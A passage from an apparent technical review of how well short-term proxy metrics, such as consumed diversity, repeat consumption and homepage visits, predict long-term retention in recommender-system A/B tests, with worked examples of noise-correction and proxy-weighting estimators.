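However, the entropy experiment measured long-term visiting with another proxy. The researchers chose entropy because it helped predict which occasional users would visit frequently months later, but they do not report whether the new reward turned more occasional users into frequent ones over that period. We can only infer that it did from the second proxy, and the researchers give no evidence of how well that proxy predicts the effects of a product change. The homepage experiment measured visiting frequency directly, but it also did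 not show whether the increase lasted for months.

### The study against the surrogacy assumption

The live experiments support the two new rewards, but they give much less support for using entropy or homepage visits to judge other changes to a recommender, because showing that one treatment works does not show that the surrogate will predict the effect of the next treatment.

Prentice's four criteria make the gap easier to see:

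| Criterion | Entropy | Homepage visits |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment affects the outcome | a proxy for long-term visiting rose | visiting frequency rose |
| Treatment affects the surrogate | users consumed more topics | users visited the homepage more often |
| The surrogate predicts the outcome | modestly, in the logs | more strongly, in the logs |
| Given the surrogate, treatment makes no difference to the outcome | not tested | not tested |

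The study did not test one criterion, the surrogacy assumption. The researchers could have checked it roughly by comparing users in the two arms who had the same entropy and the same earlier habits. If those with the new recommender still visited more often, either the reward also affected visits other than through entropy, or the users being compared differed in unrecorded traits. Such a check would reveal little for homepage visits, because someone who returns to the homepage more often is almost by definition visiting more often. That surrogate is close to an early measurement of the outcome.

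There are good reasons to doubt the assumption for entropy. The new reward encouraged diversity, but its largest multipliers also went to people who had consumed very little. Training therefore put more weight on light users, who may have received better recommendations for that reason alone. The researchers also added each user's current entropy as an input to the new recommender, which could have helped it predict what people would enjoy even if consuming more topics does nothing to bring them back.

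The new recommender also keeps running after the surrogate has been measured. The prediction model used behaviour from the first four weeks. If a company adopts a new recommender permanently, what it shows people in the third month will affect their visits in the fourth, and none of that effect will pass through their entropy in the first month. Sigerson and colleagues point out that any permanent change to a platform therefore violates the classical surrogacy assumption. They add that analysts can still estimate the part of the effect that passes through the surrogate if they make other assumptions about how the effects are related.

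Hidden common causes are the other main threat. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) explains that they can violate the assumption even in a perfectly conducted trial. They are very likely on a platform. For example, a person who has just taken up cooking may watch videos on several new topics this month and visit more often for the rest of the year, whatever the recommender does.

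Wang and colleagues argued that random forests reduce this danger. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the users, drawn with replacement. They reasoned that a behaviour that remains important across many such samples is "more likely to be causal".

This argument is mistaken because resampling does not remove confounding when every sample comes from the same population. In the earlier example of leisured and busy users, each new sample would contain both kinds in about equal numbers, so the number of topics would look important every time. Resampling shows whether a pattern could be an accident of which users were in the data, but that was not the main risk with 2 million users. To learn more, the researchers would need groups in which leisure and topics were related differently, or experiments that changed the number of topics directly.

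Dividing users by how much they consumed is a better safeguard because it compares people with similar recorded activity. The drop in AUC from 0.69 to about 0.61 suggests that this removed a good deal of confounding. But it can adjust only for what the logs contain. Two people who each watched five videos in a fortnight may differ greatly in how much free time they have or why they watch. Sigerson and colleagues report that some workshop participants from media platforms doubted that anyone could ever fully remove the confounding between short-term and long-term engagement.

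*DCEO* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of search rankings at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, objects to the general practice of choosing signals from logs on the basis that they predict the long-term outcome. This is a fair criticism of how the Google researchers selected their surrogates, but it is less fair to their study as a whole, because they then tested two of the surrogates in live experiments, where either could have failed.

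Medical researchers would also ask for a trial-level association, but the 2022 study reports only one treatment designed to raise entropy and one designed to increase homepage visits, so each surrogate has a single data point. Testing the entropy reward with other factors, such as 1, 2 and 10 in place of 5, would have shown whether larger increases in entropy went with larger increases in visiting. Even then, all the data points would have come from one way of raising entropy, and other ways may have different effects. In the 2021 study, two training methods made recommendations more diverse to a similar degree, but only one significantly increased users' enjoyment.

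## Other evidence that diversity and repeat consumption predict retention

Google's 2022 study tested one way to diversify what people consume. Other research includes comparisons between users, experiments that change recommendations, and simulations. The comparisons show large differences in retention between people with broad and narrow tastes. The experiments that measured return visits found gains of about 0.1% or less, and each also changed things other than diversity or repetition.

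### Recommended and consumed diversity

Diversity can describe the items a platform recommends or the items people consume. A home page with 20 videos on 20 topics has high recommended diversity, but a visitor who only watches cooking videos still has low consumed diversity.

The company decides how varied the page is, so recommended diversity is part of the treatment Z, like the dose of a drug. Consumed diversity is the user's response, like a patient's blood pressure, and only a response can mediate the recommendation's effect on later visits. Consumed diversity may not mediate the whole effect, however, because a page full of unfamiliar topics may also irritate people who keep watching the same things.

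A Netflix study shows how far apart the two kinds of diversity can be. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a model of daily viewing choices to data on two million American users and about 7,000 titles. They then used it to predict what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommendations:

| Replacement | Engagement | Diversity of what people watch |
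|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | barely higher |
| The most popular titles | −12% | much lower |
| An older personalised method | −4% | much lower |

The model predicts that recommending random titles would make the recommendations very varied, but people would watch less and their viewing would be hardly more varied. Netflix did not test this by showing anyone a random home page. It did run an experiment that randomly changed how prominently it recommended different categories, and the model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did. But that experiment was a much milder change than random recommendations.

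The study did not measure retention. It treats consumed diversity as a strong proxy for retention because earlier research, including Google's 2022 study, found that the two are correlated. This assumes that if users with more diverse consumption are more likely to stay, a change that increases diversity will also increase retention. Medical researchers have learned to distrust this kind of inference from an individual-level association to a treatment effect.

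### Diverse listeners are more likely to stay

Much of the case for diversity rests on a study of Spotify, the music streaming service. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, represented each song as a list of 40 numbers, learned from more than 850 million playlists, so that songs which often appear together have similar numbers. A listener's score is the average similarity between the songs they played and the centre of their listening:

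score = Σ wⱼ cos(sⱼ, μ) / Σ wⱼ

Here sⱼ is the vector for song j, wⱼ is how often the listener played it, and μ is the average of the song vectors, weighted by plays. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for those of unrelated songs. Someone who plays two unrelated songs equally often scores 0.71, and someone who plays three equally often scores 0.58. Anderson and colleagues call listeners with high scores specialists and those with low scores generalists.

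Researchers scored tens of millions of paying subscribers on the diversity of their listening in July 2018 and checked who was still active a year later. To separate diversity from activity, they compared people who had played similar numbers of tracks. Among the least active subscribers, specialists, whose listening was less diverse, left at a rate 30 percentage points above the overall average, while generalists, whose listening was more diverse, left at a rate 5 points above it. Among highly active subscribers, specialists were 3 points above the average and generalists 7 points below. Generalists on the free service were also more likely to start paying, by as much as 35 points among the most active.

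These gaps are far larger than any effect in the experiments described below, and Anderson and colleagues leave open whether diversity causes them. People who love music may both listen widely and keep their subscriptions. Part of the gap among the least active users may also come from how the score is calculated. A user who played only one song in a month scores exactly 1, the most specialised score possible, and was probably already losing interest.

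They also found that a listener's diversity score in one month had a correlation of 0.72 with the next month's score and 0.56 with the score a year later. Diversity therefore seems to be largely a lasting trait, which a recommender may have little power to change. The subscribers whose listening did become more diverse over the year relied less on algorithmic playlists and radio and more on music they had collected themselves, so the data mostly describe people who sought variety on their own. Variety that comes from an algorithm may not have the same relation to retention, in which case the comparability assumption would fail.

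*ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) reports a similar correlation on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. It counts the categories in which a user has given enough positive feedback over seven days, and finds that users with more such categories have higher retention. As in Google's logs, heavier use alone could produce some of this correlation.

### Experiments that changed the recommendations

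*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised test that Spotify ran on podcasts in April and May 2019. The participants were 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Each saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the home screen. For the treatment group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details. The control group saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age group, gender and country.

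YouTube has experimented with diversity for longer. Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, used a statistical model that favours sets of videos that are good individually and unlike each other. In its general form, the probability of choosing two videos with quality q₁ and q₂ and similarity s is proportional to

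q₁² q₂² (1 − s²)

The last factor is 0.99 when the similarity is 0.1 and 0.19 when it is 0.9, so a very similar pair needs much higher values on the other factors to be selected. The study reports substantial short-term and long-term increases in engagement.

A later YouTube experiment tested a method that diversifies recommendations by what viewers want from a visit. Wang, Soldo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, distinguish an intent to explore, meaning to watch creators new to the viewer, from an intent to watch familiar ones. A model estimates the probability of each intent, and the algorithm fills the page from the top, recalculating the probabilities after each video as if the viewer had rejected it. Suppose the probability of an intent to explore is 0.6, and a viewer with that intent has a 50% chance of enjoying the first exploratory video, while a viewer with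 the other intent has no chance of enjoying it. By Bayes' theorem, a rejection lowers the probability of an intent to explore to (0.6 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.3), or 0.43, so the next video is more likely to come from a familiar creator.

The Kuaishou experiment changed how the app learns preferences. A recommender normally learns from reactions to videos it selected, which can reinforce its earlier choices. Kuaishou inserts randomly chosen videos into a small share of feeds and trains a second model on people's reactions to them. The new ranking used that model's scores.

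| Experiment | Users and duration | Consumed diversity | Return visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify, personalised podcasts | 852,937 for two weeks | entropy of podcast categories 11.51% lower among podcast listeners, 21.16% higher among all users | not reported |
| YouTube, diversity by intent | number and duration undisclosed | more topics per user | daily active users +0.05% |
| Kuaishou, less biased ranking | a 10% split of user traffic, over a period described as long-term | interest categories per user +0.097% | daily active users +0.069%, main retention metric +0.029% |

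In the Spotify experiment, personalisation increased average entropy across everyone, even though the average was lower among people who played podcasts. The result is often cited as evidence that personalisation narrows what people consume, but that reading leaves out the people who played none. Personalisation raised the number of people who played at least one podcast by 36%, while the average entropy of those listeners was about 12% lower. Someone who plays no podcasts has an entropy of zero, so the average across everyone changed by a factor of 1.36 × 0.88, an increase of about 20%, which is close to the reported figure.

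Randomisation protects only the comparison of all users. The personalised row attracted people who would otherwise have played no podcast, so the listeners in the two groups were different kinds of people. Holtz and colleagues tried to correct for this with principal stratification, by estimating the effect on people who would have played a podcast with either row. Entropy fell by 0.070 among these people, almost exactly the raw difference of 0.071. However, the correction assumes that age, gender and account age capture every relevant difference between the kinds of listener, which is unlikely.

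The measure is also crude. It divides each podcast evenly among the categories its makers assigned it, so one episode of a parenting podcast with four categories gives an entropy of 1.39, while two episodes from different podcasts with one category each give at most 0.69. It also ignores music. A subscriber who plays a podcast for the first time has arguably broadened their use of Spotify, even if every podcast they play is about football.

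Holtz and colleagues warn that narrower listening could make more subscribers leave, but they base this on the correlation Anderson and colleagues found. Holtz and colleagues tracked podcast listening until mid-July, and the effects shrank quickly once the test ended. Spotify had given the personalised row to everyone by late May, so the later data are weak evidence of what years of personalised recommendations would do.

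The YouTube and Kuaishou experiments are stronger evidence because they measured return visits directly and found that consumed diversity and return visits rose together. We would also expect small gains on mature platforms. YouTube's control group already had diversification similar to that of the 2018 and 2022 studies, so the 0.05% gain was in addition to whatever that diversification had achieved.

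Neither experiment isolates the effect of diversity. On Kuaishou, people also finished 0.277% more videos, which suggests the new ranking was better at finding videos they liked. More accurate recommendations could have both widened people's interests and brought them back, even if wider interests did not themselves improve retention. The 95% confidence interval for the main retention metric, from 0.005% to 0.055%, also barely excludes zero.

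Companies may also be more likely to publish experiments that worked. Jiang and colleagues mention that earlier attempts to make recommendations more diverse on Pinterest, a site for saving and sharing images, cut clicks and saves by more than 1%. They give no retention figures for those attempts, so we do not know whether the changes helped or hurt retention.

### When more variety stops helping

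The most informative result for judging diversity as a proxy comes from YouTube's tests of different strengths of diversification. Wang, Soldo and colleagues ranked videos by

quality × (chance of satisfying the viewer's intents)^γ

and varied γ from 0.005 to 0.04. With each increase, people watched videos on more topics, while the average predicted relevance of the recommendations fell. Daily active users rose at first, peaked at a γ of about 0.02, and then fell back. A team that chose the setting with the highest consumed diversity would have picked 0.04 and lost some of the return visits it wanted.

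Consumed diversity was therefore a good guide at low settings but a bad one at high settings, even though the platform and method were the same. A plausible reason is that relevance fell, which can put people off without reducing the number of topics they watch. The location of the peak is probably imprecise, because the total gain at the best setting was only 0.05%. That figure may also be slightly too high if the team chose the setting for its high number of daily users.

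In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) study whether the right amount of variety differs between people. They define saturation as the point where more exploration no longer increases a user's expected benefit. They used four standard algorithms to generate recommendation lists for two public datasets, which cover film ratings by 6,040 people and music listening by 1,000. They grouped the lists by variety and checked how often a list contained the item the person chose next.

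In the music data, this hit rate fell steadily with variety for one algorithm and rose before levelling off for another. The curves were flatter in the film data. People with short histories reached saturation earlier. If that last finding is right, it is a problem for Google's entropy reward, which gave its largest bonuses for new topics to people who had consumed the least.

However, nobody in these datasets saw the recommendations, so the results cannot show that people grew tired of novelty. A varied list may be less likely to include a person's next choice. Ayiku and colleagues also did not vary diversity at random. Lists may be more varied for people whose tastes are harder to predict, and people with short histories are hard to predict with any algorithm.

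Results from a small live system point in the same direction but have a similar weakness. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) reports that, over 53 days, the click rate was 65.37% for standard recommendations and 3.30 percentage points lower in a mode with more diversity. Users chose the mode themselves, so the difference may partly reflect who switched it on and when. The comparison also uses clicks, which can fall even when retention rises.

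### Simulated feedback loops

Recommendations influence what people consume, and platforms then train their recommenders on that consumption. A test of a few weeks may miss the cumulative effect of this loop, so some researchers simulate it. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), simulated users shop or listen to music for two years. The simulation starts from real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. At each choice, a user picks from the recommendations with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses independently. The simulation retrains the recommender every month.

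At the end of the two years, music listeners who relied more on recommendations spread their plays more evenly over artists than listeners who relied on them less. Shoppers showed the same pattern more weakly. But over time, consumption became less even at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that recommendations appear to increase diversity only when consumption is measured at a single moment, and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

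The second conclusion is too strong, because consumption also became less evenly spread when the adoption rate was zero, meaning users ignored the recommender. Part of the decline is built into the simulation. When users choose independently, 40% of the items they consider are their own past favourites, so they tend to repeat their early choices.

How diversity is measured may contribute to the decline. Barlacchi and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, calculated only over items the person has consumed at least once. It is 0 when someone has consumed all of those items equally often and approaches 1 when one item dominates. Someone who has played one artist twice and two others once each has a coefficient of 0.17. If their plays grow to 10, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 across six artists, the coefficient rises to 0.45, which counts as a loss of diversity even though the number of artists has doubled.

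The simulation also cannot measure effects on retention, because each simulated user consumes as many items each day as the real person did, regardless of what is recommended.

### Repetition as settled interest or as boredom

Researchers disagree about whether repetition is a good sign. The Google researchers read rising repeat consumption as a sign that people had developed settled interests. YouTube's later experiment counted repeated visits to a newly discovered creator as evidence of high-quality exploration. One version, which treated each creator as a separate intent, raised these visits by 0.30% and daily active users by 0.05%.

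By contrast, *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of music streaming, treats repeated listening as a lack of diversity. Anderson and colleagues' score implicitly does the same, because it weights songs by plays. Someone who plays two unrelated songs equally often scores 0.71, but someone who plays one nine times and the other once scores 0.91, which makes them look like a specialist. On this view, people may repeat things out of habit or because the recommender has stopped offering anything new they like, and they may soon get bored.

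The repeat share can rise when a listener becomes keener or when they lose interest. Suppose a listener plays ten old favourites and ten new songs in a fortnight, a repeat share of 50%. The share rises to 80% if they become keener and play 40 favourites and ten new songs, or if they lose interest and play eight favourites and two new songs. To tell these cases apart, an analyst would need to look at the number of repeats and the number of new items separately, and at which changed first.

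Feedback loops could produce either pattern. In Barlacchi and colleagues' music simulation, the most popular items gained plays mainly from repeat listening by existing listeners and attracted hardly any new ones. *Follow the guides* found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations can push repetition in opposite directions, depending on the type of listener. It also found that French radio stations usually repeated music more than streaming users did, so music supply can be repetitive without personalisation.

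Pinterest tested a form of repetition in a randomised experiment that measured retention. Jiang and colleagues trained the ranking system to predict whether someone would save an image, called a pin, and later return to it. A return counted if the person saw the pin again in their own collection on the same day or clicked on it there within a week. The same-day views were almost three times as common as the clicks. The researchers added this prediction to the ranking formula with a weight 1.27 times that of an ordinary save. The test ran from 29 April to 26 June 2025, with about 12 million users in each group.

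| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Same-day views of saved pins | +0.65% |
| Return clicks on saved pins within seven days | +1.18% |
| Pins saved | +0.94% |
| Total time on Pinterest | +0.39% |
| Active users | +0.10% |

The experiment shows that this ranking brought slightly more people back over two months, but not that repetition was the reason. The system recommended new pins that people were likely to revisit, so it also changed what they saw the first time. Saves rose most in topics such as beauty and architecture and did worst in topics such as finance and health. Better first impressions could explain the extra visits. The proxy also overlaps with the outcome, as homepage visits did in Google's study. A more direct test would randomly vary how often people see things they have already saved or played, without changing the new recommendations.

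Even people who return to the same item can stop once they no longer need it. For pins about planning events, 18.8% of return clicks in the first week after saving came three to six days after the save, compared with 10.6% for pins about finance. Someone planning a wedding has good reason to keep going back to the same ideas, but only until the wedding.

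## Learning from past experiments which proxy metrics to trust

Pinterest's test produced a pair of effects, one on return visits to saved pins and one on active users. A large platform has hundreds of such pairs from past tests. Analysts can fit a line to them, as cancer researchers do with a set of trials, and use it to predict the next test's effect on the north star metric from its effect on the proxy metric.

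Comparing experiments removes the confounding that biases comparisons between users. Suppose that whether users stay depends only on their leisure time, as on the earlier invented platform, and that the platform runs 100 tests of rankings that add topics. All 100 true effects on retention would be zero, so the line would correctly be flat. Economists call the random assignment an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes S and is related to Y only through S. In a 2023 study, Bibaut and colleagues treat every past experiment as an instrument.

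The method requires at least as many tests as there are metrics in the proxy, and each test must have run long enough to record the north star. Sigerson and colleagues say that many organisations have too few such tests.

### Why fake experiments show a strong relation

As in the simulated cancer-screening trials, chance differences between the two arms distort the estimated effects on both S and Y. If the treatment arm happens to contain more people with free time, both estimates come out too high. A line fitted to many such tests will therefore slope upwards even if no change had any effect. Platforms are especially prone to this problem because most of their changes have tiny effects.

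Analysts can see the problem by creating placebo experiments. They randomly reshuffle which users of real tests count as treated, so that the true effects are all zero. Sigerson and colleagues warn that the estimated effects on different metrics will still be strongly related. Practitioners at Meta have pointed out that the correlation across such experiments equals the correlation across users, according to *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026), a study from the online retailer Zalando.

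Real archives mix true effects with this noise. Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate the mixture with simulated data. The true effects on the proxy and the north star each have a variance of 0.01 across experiments, and their correlation is 0.2. The noise in each estimate has a variance of 0.02, and its correlation is 0.7. The estimated effects therefore have

covariance = 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.016

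variance = 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03

and their correlation is 0.016/0.03, or 0.53. A weak proxy looks like a fairly good one. The variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the number of users, so we can also work out what larger tests would show:

| Users in each test | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.2 | Observed correlation if the true one is −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| As in the simulation | 0.53 | 0.40 |
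| Ten times as many | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| A hundred times as many | 0.21 | −0.18 |

The last column could describe clicks on a platform whose teams often experiment with clickbait. People who click more also buy more, but the changes that raise clicks tend to lower purchases. In small tests, clicks would still look like a useful proxy. Adding more tests of the same size wouldn't help, because the analyst would only measure the wrong correlation more precisely.

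Tripuraneni and colleagues call their example exaggerated, but the noise in many of Google's proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term outcome. In *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) measured the distortion in Netflix's data by keeping only some of the users in each of 96 comparisons between a treatment and a control group. The line relating a short-term metric to a long-term one was about 50% steeper with one million users per experiment than with 15 million.

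Shared noise can also make a whole validation meaningless. In *PROXIMA*, Amudala (2026) randomly divided a public dataset of about 14 million observations from an advertising trial into 50 "experiments" and found a correlation of 0.42 between effects on an early metric based on website visits and effects on purchases. But all 50 tested the same advertising, so their true effects were the same and the correlation can only reflect shared noise. The proxy also predicted the direction of the effect correctly in all 50, but this amounts to only one success because the true effect was the same each time.

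### Separating true effects from noise

The most direct remedy is to subtract the noise. Because a platform has millions of users, it can estimate very precisely how its metrics vary and correlate across them. In the example, subtracting the noise from the observed figures leaves a covariance of 0.016 − 0.014 = 0.002 and a variance of 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01. The slope is then 0.002/0.01 = 0.2, the correct value. Bibaut and colleagues call this method the total covariance estimator. In its simple form, it assumes that the metrics vary and correlate across users in the same way in every experiment.

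When Netflix's experiments were artificially shrunk, subtraction reduced the error in the estimated covariance by about 63%. The benchmark was the same method's estimate from the full experiments, so this result shows that the method gives more stable answers at different sample sizes, but not that they are correct.

Another method they studied, jackknife instrumental variables, does not need equal noise. For each user, the analyst multiplies that person's contribution to the effect on one metric by the effect on the other metric, estimated from everyone else in the test. A user with an unusual amount of free time then influences only one of the two numbers in each product, so the products do not pick up the shared noise. However, the analyst has to process every user's record in every experiment.

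Splitting each experiment in two applies the same idea more cheaply. The analyst estimates the effect on the proxy from one random half of the users and the effect on the north star from the other half. The two estimates share a true effect but no users, so their errors are independent. Errors in the proxy's effect can still flatten the line, however. In the example, each half has twice the noise variance, so an ordinary regression would give a slope of 0.002/(0.01 + 0.04), or only 0.04. The analyst must instead divide by the covariance between the proxy's effects in the two halves:

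slope = Cov(α̂ in one half, β̂ in the other) / Cov(α̂ in one half, α̂ in the other)

As before, α̂ and β̂ are the estimated effects on the proxy and the outcome. The result is 0.002/0.01 = 0.2. A company only has to store a few averages for each half, but the estimates are noisier.

Google uses a hierarchical model much like those used in medical statistics. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that each experiment's true effects come from a joint normal distribution, and that the experiment adds noise of a known size and correlation. They then estimate the distribution of true effects that best explains the results. The model automatically gives more weight to larger experiments. However, it assumes that the next experiment will come from the same population as the old ones, which the researchers acknowledge is a strong assumption.

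Limited-information maximum likelihood (LIML) works differently. It looks for the slope b at which the leftover β̂ − bα̂ most resembles pure noise, by minimising

Var(β̂ − bα̂) / Var(noise in β̂ − bα̂)

If treatments affect the long-term outcome only through the proxy, the correct slope leaves just noise, and the ratio is 1. In simulations by Bibaut and colleagues that met this condition, LIML was more precise than subtraction, especially in small experiments.

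### Effects that bypass the proxy

These methods differ in what they assume about effects that do not pass through the proxy. For experiment i, we can write the true effect on the north star as

β_i = bα_i + d_i

where α_i is the effect on the proxy and d_i is the direct effect. LIML assumes that d_i is zero in every experiment. This is the surrogacy assumption's ban on bypassing paths, and breaking it can be disastrous. In Google's simulated example, the proxy accounts for only 4% of the variation in true effects on the north star. LIML would converge on a slope of −1 instead of 0.2, so it would get even the direction wrong.

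Noise subtraction, the jackknife and splitting all tolerate direct effects, but they estimate

Cov(α, β) / Var(α) = b + Cov(α, d) / Var(α)

This equals b only if the direct effects are unrelated to the effects on the proxy. Clickbait can break that condition, because the headlines that attract the most extra clicks may also annoy people the most. The estimated slope would then still describe what usually happens when one of these changes raises clicks, but it would poorly predict the effect of a change that raised clicks by making search results more relevant.

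The hierarchical model does not separate a change's effects through the proxy from its direct effects on the north star. Direct effects weaken the correlation between the proxy and the north star, or strengthen it if they usually move the north star in the same direction as the effects through the proxy. The model's forecasts are sound as long as future changes bypass the proxy in the same ways past changes did.

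A company can also try to measure the other path. In the 2023 study, Bibaut and colleagues show that a second short-term metric can stand in for effects that bypass the first. For example, complaints might reflect annoyance that clicks don't measure. The analyst looks for a combination of the metrics whose average matches that of the north star in every arm of the past experiments, and doesn't need to know which metric represents which path. The experiments must move the metrics in sufficiently varied ways, and the benefit of raising the surrogate must not depend on whose surrogate the treatment raises. The second condition rules out one way the surrogate paradox can arise.

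### Which past experiments are relevant

Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop where most participants thought a proxy works only among experiments of the same kind. A formula learned from notification tests could be very misleading for a ranking test. At least one participant thought broader metrics could apply across several kinds of test. A plausible compromise is to group experiments by the mechanism they affect, but this leaves fewer experiments in each group.

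The long experiments that remain are also an unrepresentative sample, because teams tend to stop tests with very large effects early, especially when the effects are bad. An analyst therefore has little evidence about how well the proxy detects serious harm, and has to assume that it works as well for harmful changes as for helpful ones.

Two examples of using such records come from Meta. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2026 case study by Day and colleagues in which past experiments serve as instruments for training a model that predicts the long-run effects of new ones. The training penalises complicated models, which helps when experiments are few. *proxymate* (2026) describes a financial risk team whose main outcome, nonpayment, takes more than 60 days to become known. The team used 22 past experiments to compare a machine-learning model's predicted effects with the eventual effects on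 nonpayment.

In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) predict a new experiment's later effect using only the past experiments whose treatment effects followed the most similar path in the first weeks. They fit a regression to those experiments and apply it to the new one. They tried this on 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, using effects from days 6 to 19 to predict the effect on day 55.

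The reservoir method's forecasts were more accurate than those from two methods that predict the average outcome in each arm and subtract one from the other. One reason is that treatment effects did not follow the same trend as the outcomes themselves (p = 0.00002), so a model that learns how average outcomes change over two months may mispredict how the difference between two arms changes. The reservoir method also needs only daily averages, so it runs in minutes or less, whereas working with every user's data can take hours or days.

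The DoorDash results leave it unclear how well the method handles shared noise. Its theory assumes that each experiment has so many users that noise is negligible. In the accuracy test, the early effects and the day-55 effects came from the same experiments, so forecasts could score well partly by predicting noise. Hartog and colleagues had only aggregate data, so they could not compare their method with a surrogate index built from individual users' data. The method avoids the surrogacy assumption, but a new kind of change could still resemble old ones for three weeks and then diverge.

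### Removing noise can worsen the choice of proxy

A company choosing among many proxies needs to rank them, and a less biased estimate of each one's quality does not always give a better ranking. Provenzano demonstrates this with two invented proxies:

| | True covariance with the north star | Covariance from shared noise | Observed covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Proxy B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

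Proxy A is better, and it leads by 0.8 in the observed figures. Subtracting the noise covariance gives the correct values but reduces A's lead to 0.2. It doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of experiments. To rank the proxies correctly as often as before, the company would therefore need a standard error a quarter as large, which requires 16 times as many experiments.

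This happens only if proxies with more shared noise also tend to be better proxies, which was the case at Zalando. Provenzano used 262 experiments, with a median of 2.25 million customers per arm, and 69 candidate proxies for profit during the test and the following four weeks. Provenzano split each experiment's customers in two to measure how well each proxy tracked profit without shared noise. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the amount of shared noise. The north star was also so noisy that true effects accounted for only about a tenth of the variance in its measured effects.

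In a simulation based on these data, the uncorrected correlation put two randomly chosen proxies in the right order 82% of the time. Subtracting the noise covariance lowered this to 73% or 64%, depending on how the result was scaled. Correcting only for the noise in the proxy's own effects raised accuracy from 82% to 85%. When Provenzano removed the shared noise covariance from the simulated data, the uncorrected ranking was right only 60% of the time, and most of the corrections did better.

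The evidence from the real archive is less conclusive. Most of the 69 candidates are combinations of the same 14 metrics. For those 14 alone, the rank correlation was 0.50 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.90). On experiments held back from the ranking, the methods performed in roughly the order the simulation predicted, but no single difference was statistically significant. On a platform where clickbait is common, the opposite pattern could hold, and keeping the noise would favour the worst proxies. A company can check its own archive by splitting experiments before deciding whether to correct for noise.

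### Why the best proxy depends on the size of the test

Even a company that knew every proxy's true correlation with the north star would not always choose the highest. It sees only an estimate of a new change's effect on the proxy. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore define a proxy's quality as the correlation between that estimate and the true effect on the north star:

quality = corr(α, β) / √(1 + noise variance of α̂ / variance of α)

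The numerator is high if the proxy is well aligned with the north star. The denominator is close to 1 if a test can measure the proxy precisely. In an invented example, frequent visits have a true correlation of 0.8 with the north star, but in a test with one million users their noise variance is eight times the variance of the true effects. Clicks have a true correlation of only 0.5, but their noise variance equals the variance of their true effects:

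| Users in the test | Quality of frequent visits | Quality of clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 10 million | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 100 million | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The company should use clicks in the smallest test and frequent visits in the larger ones. It can also combine several proxies, with weights that depend on the size of the test. These weights come from the same calculation that investors use to balance return against risk. The company gains little from giving large weights to two proxies that measure nearly the same thing, much like an investor who buys two shares that rise and fall together.

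Tripuraneni and colleagues tried this with three proxies and 307 A/B tests of a Google recommender, which ranged from about one million to 100 million users. On tests held back from the fitting, their combination had a quality of 0.302, against 0.279 for a combination with fixed weights. This is a modest gain, and the quality itself is low. If the effects follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, the estimated proxy effect has the same sign as the true north star effect with probability

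1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π

which is about 60%. Many of the mistakes would concern changes that barely affect the north star, so they would cost the company little.

### Blending the proxy with the north star

Some companies can observe the north star at the end of a test but cannot measure it precisely. Chou's 2026 study recommends a weighted average of the two estimated effects:

blend = a × (effect on the proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on the north star)

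The company launches the change if the blend is significantly above zero. It chooses the weight a to make the total expected gain in the north star as large as possible. For large enough tests, the best weights are approximately

(a, 1 − a) ∝ (Σ + (1 + z²) 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

Here Σ holds the variances and covariance of the true effects across experiments, Ω holds the variances and covariance of the two metrics across users, and n is the number of users per arm. Γ lists the covariance between the true effects on each metric and the true effects on the north star, and z is the significance threshold. As n grows, the noise term 2Ω/n disappears and all the weight moves to the north star.

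In Chou's main simulation, true effects have a variance of 1 on the proxy and 0.01 on the north star, with a covariance of 0.08, so their correlation is 0.8. Across users, the metrics have variances of 25 and 16 and a covariance of 8. The threshold z is 1.645. With 1,000 users per arm, (1 + z²) × 2/n is 0.0074, and the matrix to invert is

| | Proxy | North star |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 1 + 0.0074 × 25 = 1.185 | 0.08 + 0.0074 × 8 = 0.139 |
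| North star | 0.139 | 0.01 + 0.0074 × 16 = 0.129 |

Multiplying the inverse of this matrix by Γ = (0.08, 0.01) gives numbers in the ratio 0.0089 to 0.0007, so the proxy's weight is 0.93. The same calculation for larger tests gives the proxy a weight of 0.37 with 5,000 users per arm, 0.21 with 10,000 and 0.11 with 20,000.

These weights apply to the metrics on their original scales, which makes the proxy look less important than it is. A typical true effect is 1 on the proxy but 0.1 on the north star. With 10,000 users per arm, a typical proxy effect therefore moves the blend by 0.21, compared with 0.08 for a typical north star effect.

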